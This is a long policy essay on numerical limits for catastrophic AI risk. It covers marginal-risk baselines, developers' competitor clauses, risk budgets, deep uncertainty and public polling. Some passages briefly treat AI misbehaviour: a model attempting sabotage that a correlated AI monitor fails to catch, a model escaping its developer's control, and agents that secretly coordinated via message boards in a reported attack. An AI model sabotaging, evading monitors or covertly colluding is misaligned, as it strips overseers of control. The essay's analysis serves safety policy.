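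Poor measurement makes the problem worse. If a developer's tests can't detect an increase smaller than 0.2 points, all twenty models will appear to add no risk. Raman and colleagues want developers to identify at least "substantial" increases in marginal risk, which they define as more than detectable, so their minimum standard would miss a series like this. They acknowledge the danger of a "slippery slope" and advise against comparing a new model with every other available model, because some widely available models lack adequate safeguards.

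A fixed baseline, however, attributes risk to newcomers that other developers created. If a newcomer builds the tenth model, it is held responsible for a full percentage point of risk, although its model added a tenth of that and withdrawing it would only reduce the total to 1.9 per cent. A fixed baseline measures how much danger AI has created in total, while the latest baseline measures how much difference this decision makes. HSE's scheme uses both kinds of comparison, with a ceiling on the total risk and an ALARP test for each further precaution. A regulator of AI could do the same, but if the total were too high it would have to make all the developers reduce their risks, since no single developer could reduce the total enough.

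### What the developers' policies allow

In an October 2025 review, Williams and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The company was rewriting this framework in August 2026.

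Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025. The new version kept a narrower exception that lets the company adjust its security against theft if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if some disaster would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Neither model would be necessary for the disaster, so both could fall below the threshold.

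Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. The main commitment remained absolute. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

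The third version, in force since February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, explains that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

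The company still has to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and justifies continuing on the grounds that its own model adds little, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

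Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- It has a clear lead. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then wait until it matches their precautions as far as it can tell.

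Neither promise covers the case Anthropic says it is preparing for, a close race in which one competitor is careless. In that case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. These promises may matter soon, since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

The European Code of Practice uses a stricter comparison. A company that signs the Code may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it finds no new ways for the model to cause large-scale harm, the model scores no higher on simple tests of dangerous abilities, and no known change in its design or use is likely to raise the risk. The company must also know the reference model well, so the reference will usually be one of its own models. If the new model qualifies, the company can skip some work, including evaluation by outsiders. The rule resembles GAMAB (the initials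 are French), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. Under such a rule, a company could not add 0.1 points of risk twenty times unless the tests missed the increases. The Code is less clear about comparisons with competitors' models. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its security with that of open models, but find it uncertain whether a company may match a competitor's other safeguards.

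### When each developer cites the others

Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The wording of the clauses affects how far this could go. Suppose company A blocks 99 per cent of forbidden requests and company B blocks 90. Under a rule like OpenAI's, A could drop to 91 per cent, but B could not then drop to 89, because it would be less protective than A. Safeguards would settle just above the worst developer's level. If B were stronger than A on biology and weaker on cyberattacks, each company could cite the other to lower its safeguards in the area where it was stronger, and users would end up with roughly the worse of the two standards in both areas.

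The companies would also have to establish that a competitor's model is as dangerous as it seems and that its safeguards are as weak as they seem. Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold when it released the model in 2025. A company knows even less about a competitor's model, and if it wants to save money or time, it has a reason to believe that the competitor is careless.

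Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. If a careless company has 10 million users and its bad medical advice seriously harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 10 people. A company with 500 million users that copied its safeguards would harm 500 more. Williams and colleagues also point out that attackers can combine models with different strengths.

The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* illustrates the objection with a laboratory that has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten other laboratories are just as careless, their combined chance is 9.6 per cent, and the first laboratory raises it to 10.5 per cent. It still adds 0.9 points, almost its full 1 per cent, because its leaks are independent of theirs. Competitors' carelessness reduces a developer's marginal risk only when the same harm would otherwise happen through their models. This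 is plausible for an attacker who can choose among ten similar chatbots, but much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control.

The post also argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only 3 to 10 times lower than the total. A commenter disputes this with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of causing disaster. The total chance is 99.2 per cent. If one developer stopped, the total would fall only to 96 per cent, so each developer adds 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. The excuse that one developer adds little risk therefore becomes stronger as the risk from each developer rises.

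Another objection is that developers build advanced AI because they believe their participation makes a good outcome more likely, not because they add little risk. Anthropic's argument about responsible developers is partly of this kind. But a company that claims to make the world safer by continuing should explain how, and showing that it adds little risk doesn't do that.

### A risk budget

A risk budget is a total permitted risk divided among models, developers or years. It prevents small increases in risk from adding up without limit, because each model uses up part of a fixed total.

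Suppose a government limits the chance of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 per year. If 25 frontier models are in use, an equal share for each is 1 in 250,000. Aviation authorities divided their target in a similar way among a hundred kinds of failure. If the risk stays at the yearly limit for a century, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 1 per cent.

The total risk each year depends on how many models are in use, not how many are released that year. If developers published the weights of 25 new models every year, nobody could recall the old ones, and after four years there would be 100. If their combined risk were limited to 1 in 10,000 a year, each could add only 1 in a million. A risk budget would therefore have to count an open model's risk for all the years in which people might use it. It would also need a rule about how much of the risk allowed for later years could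 be used early. If the government set the limit at 1 per cent per century, developers could use nearly all of it in ten years at 1 in 1,000 a year and leave almost nothing for the next ninety.

Failures with a common cause complicate the division because they can make the estimates for individual models wrong. If the estimates are right, a common cause can't push the total over the limit, since 25 shares of 1 in 250,000 can never add up to more than 1 in 10,000. If one flaw made all the models fail together, the chance of any failure would be lower, though the disaster would probably be larger. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 500 chance of attempting serious sabotage in a year, and that a second AI monitoring it would miss 1 attempt in 500. Multiplying these gives 1 in 250,000, exactly the model's share. But if both systems learned from similar data and have the same blind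 spot, the monitor might miss half of the attempts. The risk would then be 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the whole industry.

A regulator could hold back part of the risk budget for such errors. If it held back half, each of the 25 models would be allowed a risk of 1 in 500,000. The regulator would also have to examine the models together, because no developer can discover a shared flaw by studying only its own models.

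### How rockets got a single limit

The American rules for rocket launches include a working risk budget, which limits expected casualties, the average number of people outside the operation whom a launch would kill or seriously injure. Until 2016, debris, toxic gas and blast each had a separate limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches. A launch with 50 from debris and 5 from each of the others failed, although its total of 60 was lower than the 90 of a launch that passed with 30 from each. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards combined. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, still counts them together.

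The change also loosened the rule, because the FAA rounds to one significant figure. A launch with a risk of 149 in a million counts as 100 in a million and passes. A company called ACTA objected in its comments on the proposal that this was 50 per cent above what the Air Force and NASA allowed. The FAA answered that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. Even after the Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, valid methods gave estimates from under 2 to over 4 per cent for its chance of failure on the next flight. AI risk estimates may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the same reasoning could excuse almost any overshoot, and a regulator that rounds them should probably round up.

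The Air Force had relaxed its own limit in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches. Blue Origin, a rocket company, asked the FAA to relax the limit further, to 1 in 1,000, because officials had sometimes granted waivers up to that level for government missions. The FAA refused because it held that a normal limit should be stricter than what regulators may accept in unusual cases. Otherwise each exception would become the new normal limit.

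Launch and re-entry have separate limits, and ACTA pointed out that neither covers a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth out of control. The FAA replied that Congress had given it authority only over deliberate re-entries. The launch limit also applies to each launch separately, with no yearly total, so a hundred launches at the limit would have 0.01 expected casualties in total and a thousand would have 0.1. That is small enough to ignore for rockets. A limit on each AI model, with no limit on the number of models, would leave the same gap, and the possible harm would be far greater.

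### Who gets how much

Giving every model an equal share is the simplest way to divide a risk budget, but developers could split one model into two to get a second share. A small translation model would also get as much as the most capable system, though it would need almost none of it. Giving each company an equal share would prevent such splitting, but every new company would reduce the others' allowance.

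Dividing the allowed risk among companies by size, such as training computation or number of users, matches each company's share more closely to the harm it could cause, but it favours the largest companies. A developer with 60 per cent of the industry's computation would be allowed a risk of about 1 in 17,000 a year, while its smaller competitors would have to meet stricter limits with less money.

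Dividing the acceptable risk among models according to their benefits would allow more risk for a model that finds new medicines than for one that writes advertisements. People justify other dangerous activities in roughly this way. But someone would have to compare the benefits, and developers will claim large benefits for their own products. The comparison is harder for general-purpose models, since the same model can find medicines and write advertisements.

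Trading would let a developer that can reduce its risk cheaply sell part of its share. If one company can halve its risk for $5 million and another would have to spend $100 million, both gain from a sale at $50 million, and the total risk stays the same. American power stations have traded sulphur dioxide permits since the 1990s, but instruments in their chimneys measure their emissions. An AI developer would be selling permits based on an estimate of its own risk, and both buyer and seller would profit if that estimate were too low. Trading could also let the richest buyer concentrate the entire 1 in 10,000 risk in a single model.

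The best starting point seems to be giving each company an equal share of the acceptable risk and keeping a reserve for failures common to several companies, mainly because this needs the fewest disputed judgements. Companies should not trade shares until outsiders can check the risk estimates.

A company can enforce a risk budget on its own models, as SaferAI's framework proposes, but it can't control how much risk its competitors add. A national regulator could limit the total across developers if they needed its permission to release a model, as rocket operators need the FAA's to launch. The European AI Office comes closest to having the necessary information, since companies that sign the Code must send it their risk assessments, but it has no total budget to divide among them. If two countries each allowed their developers a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe,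 everyone would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000, so a budget for that kind of harm needs an international agreement, which a later section discusses.

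## Do numerical limits make sense when the estimates are deeply uncertain?

A risk budget is useful only if somebody can estimate how much of it each AI model uses up. Valid methods of estimating a rocket's risk may disagree by a factor of two, but serious people disagree about the risk from frontier AI by a factor of a thousand. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, while press reports usually quote Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01 per cent. Researchers call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how to model them.

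### Why the estimates are weak

The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for reactor owners who want to change the terms of their licence, separates three sources of error in a risk estimate: wrong inputs, a wrong model, and omissions. All three are serious problems in estimates of AI risk.

The inputs to these estimates are poor because there are few incidents to count. The best-known one, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use. Attackers also adapt, unlike the causes of mechanical failure. A criminal will reword a request that a filter blocks, so last year's failure rate is a poor guide to next year's.

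Experts also disagree about how to model the risk. A chatbot could help would-be bioterrorists a lot if they mainly lack knowledge, but much less if they mainly lack hands-on skill and a laboratory.

Omissions are the hardest to allow for, because nobody can measure what an analysis leaves out. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents secretly coordinated through message boards, and an analyst who had treated each agent as a separate hazard would have missed this. Even the nuclear industry had this problem. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three in about 15,000, four times the predicted rate. Three accidents are too few to establish a rate, but the study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments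 that made Three Mile Island worse or the operators' mistakes that began Chernobyl.

### One estimate, different verdicts

Suppose a government limits the yearly chance that a new model causes a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, and analysts' median estimate of that chance is 1 in 100,000. The analysts also see a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is above 1 in 1,000.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe such an estimate. Its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645σ above the middle. If the 95th percentile of the risk is 100 times the median, σ is ln(100)/1.645, or about 2.8, and the mean is about 50 times the median.

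| Figure compared with the limit | Value | Verdict at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes by a factor of 10 |
| 80th percentile | 1 in 9,500 | Just fails |
| Mean | 1 in 2,000 | Fails by a factor of 5 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails by a factor of 10 |

The evidence is the same in every row. A law that only requires the risk to be below 1 in 10,000 doesn't settle whether the developer may release this model.

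There is a good argument for using the mean. If two equally plausible theories put the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 100, a developer who goes ahead runs an overall risk of about 1 in 200, which is the mean of the two. The mean also gives the right number of expected deaths. The NRC tells reactor owners to use means for their first comparison with its guidelines.

But the mean depends heavily on the least certain part of the estimate. In the example, the top 5 per cent of the distribution accounts for 88 per cent of the mean. If the analysts had put the 95th percentile at ten times the median, the mean would be 1 in 38,000 and the model would pass. If they had put it at a thousand times, the mean would be about 1 in 15. A developer could therefore pass by doing research that narrows the range, which is a useful incentive, but it could also pass by using overconfident analysts.

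The method of combining expert estimates matters just as much. Suppose nine experts estimate a risk at 1 in a million and a tenth estimates it at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, because the tenth estimate dominates. The geometric average, which averages the logarithms, is about 1 in 320,000. A regulator has to choose the method before seeing the estimates, because choosing it afterward would amount to choosing the verdict.

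### Upper bounds and safety margins

A more cautious regulator could compare the limit with a high percentile, such as the 95th, but this ignores anything above that percentile. If analysts see a 4 per cent chance that the risk is 1 in 10 and a 96 per cent chance that it is zero, the 95th percentile is zero, although the mean is 1 in 250. The method can also be far too strict. If an attack has four independent stages and the analyst takes the 95th percentile for each, the chance that all four true values are at least that high is 1 in 160,000.

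A safety margin allows for risks left out of the calculation by requiring the calculated risk to be well below the limit. In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate how large the margin should be. Across 19 families of rockets, about 28 per cent of the first few launches failed, compared with 7 per cent over the long run. From such records, they suggest that unknown and underestimated risks are typically about four times the known ones for a complex new system built under time pressure, and up to nine times under extreme pressure. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, the known risk would then have to be below 1 in 50,000 in the first case and 1 in 100,000 in the second.

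Frontier AI fits the description of new technology built in a hurry. But the factors are meant for cases where analysts have checked the known risk against similar systems with a long record. No such systems exist for AI, so a margin of five or ten is probably too small. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin but doesn't set its size, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often include none.

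People can also mistake a warning sign for evidence of a safety margin. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a rubber seal to a third of the depth at which a test seal failed, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official inquiry, that the seals were not designed to erode at all. Similarly, if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it still stands. An AI developer would make the same mistake if an agent got past two of its three barriers and the developer was reassured because the third held.

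### Deciding without a probability

Some rules avoid probabilities altogether. In this invented example, a developer has three options, and the scores combine all the benefits and harms.

| Option | If the model is harmless | If it is dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release to vetted customers | 70 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
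| Shelve it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under a worst-case rule, the developer chooses the option with the least bad worst result and shelves the model. Under a regret rule, the developer chooses vetted release, because its largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is the smallest. Someone sure that the chance of danger is 1 per cent would release the model to everyone, since that scores 89 on average and vetted release scores 69. Release to everyone stays the best choice on average until the chance of danger passes about 3 per cent.

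The worst-case rule would require shelving the model even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. It gives no answer if shelving the model could also lead to extinction, for example through an engineered plague that AI would have stopped. The regret rule is less extreme, but adding another option can change which of the original options it recommends. It also becomes as strict as the worst-case rule if vetted release could lead to a very large loss.

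Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making, which still uses probabilities but doesn't rely on any one set of them. Analysts test each option against many plausible models and look for an option that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. Vetted release is the obvious candidate here. But analysts can test only the scenarios they think of, and whoever chooses the scenarios can steer the result.

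The NRC suggests a related approach, designing a change so that the main uncertainties don't affect the decision. A developer that left dangerous biology out of its training data might not need to know whether five groups or fifty will attempt an attack. Where possible, this seems better than arguing about the estimate.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak form of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to that, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend or when to stop. The strong form forbids an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this can forbid every option, since doing nothing is also risky. If advanced AI could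 cure diseases, for example, a ban would lead to more deaths.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer is more practical, because it determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers gave way. Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, testified that they had ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, and could not. If they had instead needed to prove that it would work, the same evidence would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

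The rule fails if no evidence could meet the standard, because it then amounts to a ban. For example, a developer can't run thousands of trials of a catastrophe to show that its rate is below 1 in 10,000. The rule also fails if the standard is so loose that a well-written document is enough to satisfy it. Drug regulators make the burden of proof workable by specifying which trials count. AI regulators would have to do the same, and accept evidence about the steps that lead to a catastrophe in place of evidence about the catastrophe itself.

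### What numbers are good for

Every release decision implies some view of how much risk is worth taking. Writing that view down as a number lets other people see it and object to it. It also lets a regulator treat different hazards consistently, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow this. A limit adds a commitment to act on the estimates.

Experts can also argue more productively when they give numbers. One may think that a model doubles the number of attackers, while another thinks that it doubles their success rate. They would not know that they disagreed if both had only written "moderate risk".

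Numerical limits don't fully prevent after-the-fact rationalising, because people can keep a numerical rule while changing what it means. NASA seems to have adopted an aviation rule that certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failure. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but when blades cracked after 1,375 seconds, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds and then argued that only a completely broken blade counted. Still, the explicit rule let Feynman reconstruct each step by comparing it with NASA's practice. He could not have done that if NASA had only promised to keep the engines acceptably safe.

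### One in a hundred thousand

The shuttle is also the best-known evidence that organisations under pressure produce low estimates. Before the accident, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Estimates for the main engines alone were 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant, 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, and 1 in 100,000 from NASA's management.

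By the managers' estimate, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000, but NASA lost Challenger on the 25th. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole programme, or about 1 in 68.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. NASA analysts later recalculated the early risk using what they learned from both accidents, and arrived at about 1 in 12 for the first flight. If that is right, the first 24 flights had only about a one-in-eight chance of all returning safely. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) finds that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell substantially only after the accidents exposed them. NASA had still become more confident after a run of successes. AI developers likewise shouldn't treat a few years without a catastrophe as strong evidence that their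 systems are safe.

This is a strong objection to letting a company's own estimate decide whether it meets a limit, but a weaker objection to having numbers. NASA's managers had not calculated their figure of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record. Officials defended it by saying that crewed spaceflight relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probability. In 1983, an analyst who did use past failures got 1 in 35. Because the managers had given a number, Feynman could point out that it meant launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose one. A claim that failure was "very unlikely" would have been harder to refute.

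A regulator can reduce the pressure by making its own estimate or hiring outsiders to make one. That is expensive, and the companies currently know far more about their models than any outsider does.

### Other objections

Critics also complain of false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and make officials too confident when they compare very different dangers. Replacing the score with a word such as "low" wouldn't help, because the estimate would be just as uncertain and the word would conceal the size of the error. The obvious remedy is to publish a range, together with the assumptions that would change the conclusion, but this only helps if the limit specifies which part of the range must fall below it.

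Another objection is that nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose technology, so nobody can add up its total risk. According to the OECD's account of an expert meeting it held with the UK AI Security Institute at the 2025 Paris AI summit, some participants raised this problem along with the lack of past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That answers the point about novelty but not the difficulty of listing every use, since a reactor does only one job. Koessler and colleagues offer a better reply, which is that courts don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause, and a regulator could likewise state which harms count. It could start with single events that do large-scale damage and for which no other company is responsible. A model could then meet the limit and still do a lot of other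 kinds of harm, which other laws would have to cover.

The most radical objection is that a probability of extinction means nothing. Two self-described proponents of technological progress, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, are sceptical of "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. They call for scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe and of the mathematics behind seemingly precise claims. They also argue that extinction is the wrong standard. A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions.

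If a probability has to be a measured frequency, then extinction has none, and a government can no more call the risk "negligible" than "10 per cent". It still has to decide what to do. A personal probability is meaningful because it shows how much a person should be willing to give up to avoid the outcome, but nobody can check it, so it is a poor basis for enforcement. The essay's suggestions point to a workable alternative, which is to limit the risk of events that kill a million people or more. That limit also caps the risk of extinction, because extinction is one of those events, and analysts can examine the pathways to it one at a time.

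### An attempt at the arithmetic

SaferAI has tried to quantify the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they first estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage in a world with little or no AI. They then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had a model with given scores on two sets of hacking tests. Finally, they repeatedly drew random values from the range for each estimate and combined them to get a distribution of yearly damage.

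In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one case, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed, and the gap widened as the tests got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the strongest models, where a limit would matter most.

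The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts mostly agreed with the human experts about probabilities, but gave lower, more certain estimates of total risk. A developer that used them in place of people would get a lower median and a narrower range, both of which would reduce the mean.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. That seems right even for cybercrime, which is the easy case because there are many past attacks to learn from. The exercise also showed where the disagreement lies, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that developers can use this to identify the tests that would reduce the uncertainty most.

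### Numbers that inform without binding

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions about AI without determining them, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used limits this way. Its guide normally rules out changes to a reactor that would raise the frequency of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 a year, but it describes its limits as "intentionally blurry". Reviewers examine a proposed change more closely as its estimated risk approaches a limit, and an owner whose estimate exceeds one may argue that the analysis was too pessimistic or left out some benefit. The owner also has to show that other reasonable assumptions wouldn't reverse the result.

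This flexibility doesn't extend to the changes that reactor owners may approve themselves. If the calculated risk of such a change is too high, the owner can't treat the guidelines as met and has to take the case to the NRC. The NRC gets discretion and the owner doesn't because only the owner has a stake in the change.

Frontier developers approve nearly all their own decisions, so the stricter rule applies to them. A developer whose estimate exceeded the limit would have to stop or persuade an outside reviewer. An estimate below the limit shouldn't be enough to permit a release, because analyses of new technologies tend to leave risks out. The rule would also give developers a reason to keep their estimates low, so the reviewer would need to check estimates below the limit too. In Europe, the AI Office could do this.

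## How much AI risk do experts and the public say they would accept?

A reviewer who checks a developer's risk estimate still needs a limit to compare it with, and one way to find a limit is to ask people. Surveys about AI measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, whether they want development slowed, and the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. Most cover only the first two, which don't show how much risk people would accept. One person may put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and find that intolerable, while another puts it at 10 per cent and thinks the benefits are worth it.

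### The American polls of September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports Politico's results, and *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports Reuters' results. Quinnipiac University Poll published its own in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

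| Poll | Sample | Danger | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity: 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" | 48% pause, since AI is "good enough"; 31% continue, for the benefits |
| Reuters and Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | 73% worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm | Slowing down would be a good thing: 55%; a bad thing: 13% |
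| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival: 38% very, 35% somewhat | 30% stop powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety; 47% slow down |

The share of people who would halt AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48 per cent chose a pause, while 22 per cent didn't know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, and only 30 per cent chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

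In two of the polls, people weighed safety against another goal. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent staying ahead. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Both majorities are large, but neither question specified how much people would have to give up, so the results don't show whether they would, for example, let China get a year ahead to cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

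The timing may matter less than it seems. In the Reuters poll, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August, a change within the margin of error. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

### What the experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The study had three rounds in late 2025 and included 272 experts, from 37 countries according to TechTarget. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, including false information, unemployment and weapons, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years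 to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

On average, the panel put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments added no new safeguards for AI. The average was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks. With "pragmatic mitigations", it still exceeded 10 per cent for five risks and 5 per cent for all 24.

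These alarming figures don't mean that the experts expect a million deaths. At the US transport department's value for a statistical life, $100 billion corresponds to about 7,000 deaths, so the financial cut-off is about 140 times lower than the one for deaths. An expert who expected a few very expensive cyberattacks could give the same answer as one who expected a pandemic. The 24 categories also overlap, so adding them up would not give a valid total. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing the risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. They never asked the panel whether 10 per cent, or any other figure, was acceptable. TechTarget's comparison with how aviation or nuclear regulators would respond comes from a commentator, not the panel.

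Researchers can expect a serious risk from AI without wanting to slow it down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 15.6 per cent chose "much faster" and only 4.8 per cent "much slower". They answered three years before the September polls and may have changed their minds since.

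The survey of 166 experts by the OECD and Oxford addressed acceptability more directly. On its scale from −2 to 2, Schuett and colleagues found support for a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and the ALARP test in between (0.90), which is essentially HSE's scheme. The experts only weakly supported basing the limits on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral about using people's revealed preferences (−0.02). They also tended to agree that other industries' limits may not suit AI (0.82). The survey didn't include a question about where the limits should lie, and nobody seems to have asked a large panel of experts.

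### Asking for a limit

Noetel and his colleagues asked 933 Australians how much risk from AI they would tolerate (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

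Noetel's article doesn't give the exact question wording, the answer options or a median. If half the sample refused a 1 per cent risk, the median limit for that bargain is at most about 1 per cent. It could be far lower, because someone who refuses 1 per cent may also refuse 1 in a million.

The refusals are striking because the offer was so generous. An average person has perhaps 40 years left, so a 1 per cent chance of death lowers their life expectancy by about 0.4 years, against a gain of 20. Someone who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept. Those who refused may have cared about future generations, disliked gambling with other people's lives, or doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. These are all sensible reasons, but they support different limits on risk, and better evidence of the benefits would remove only the last reason.

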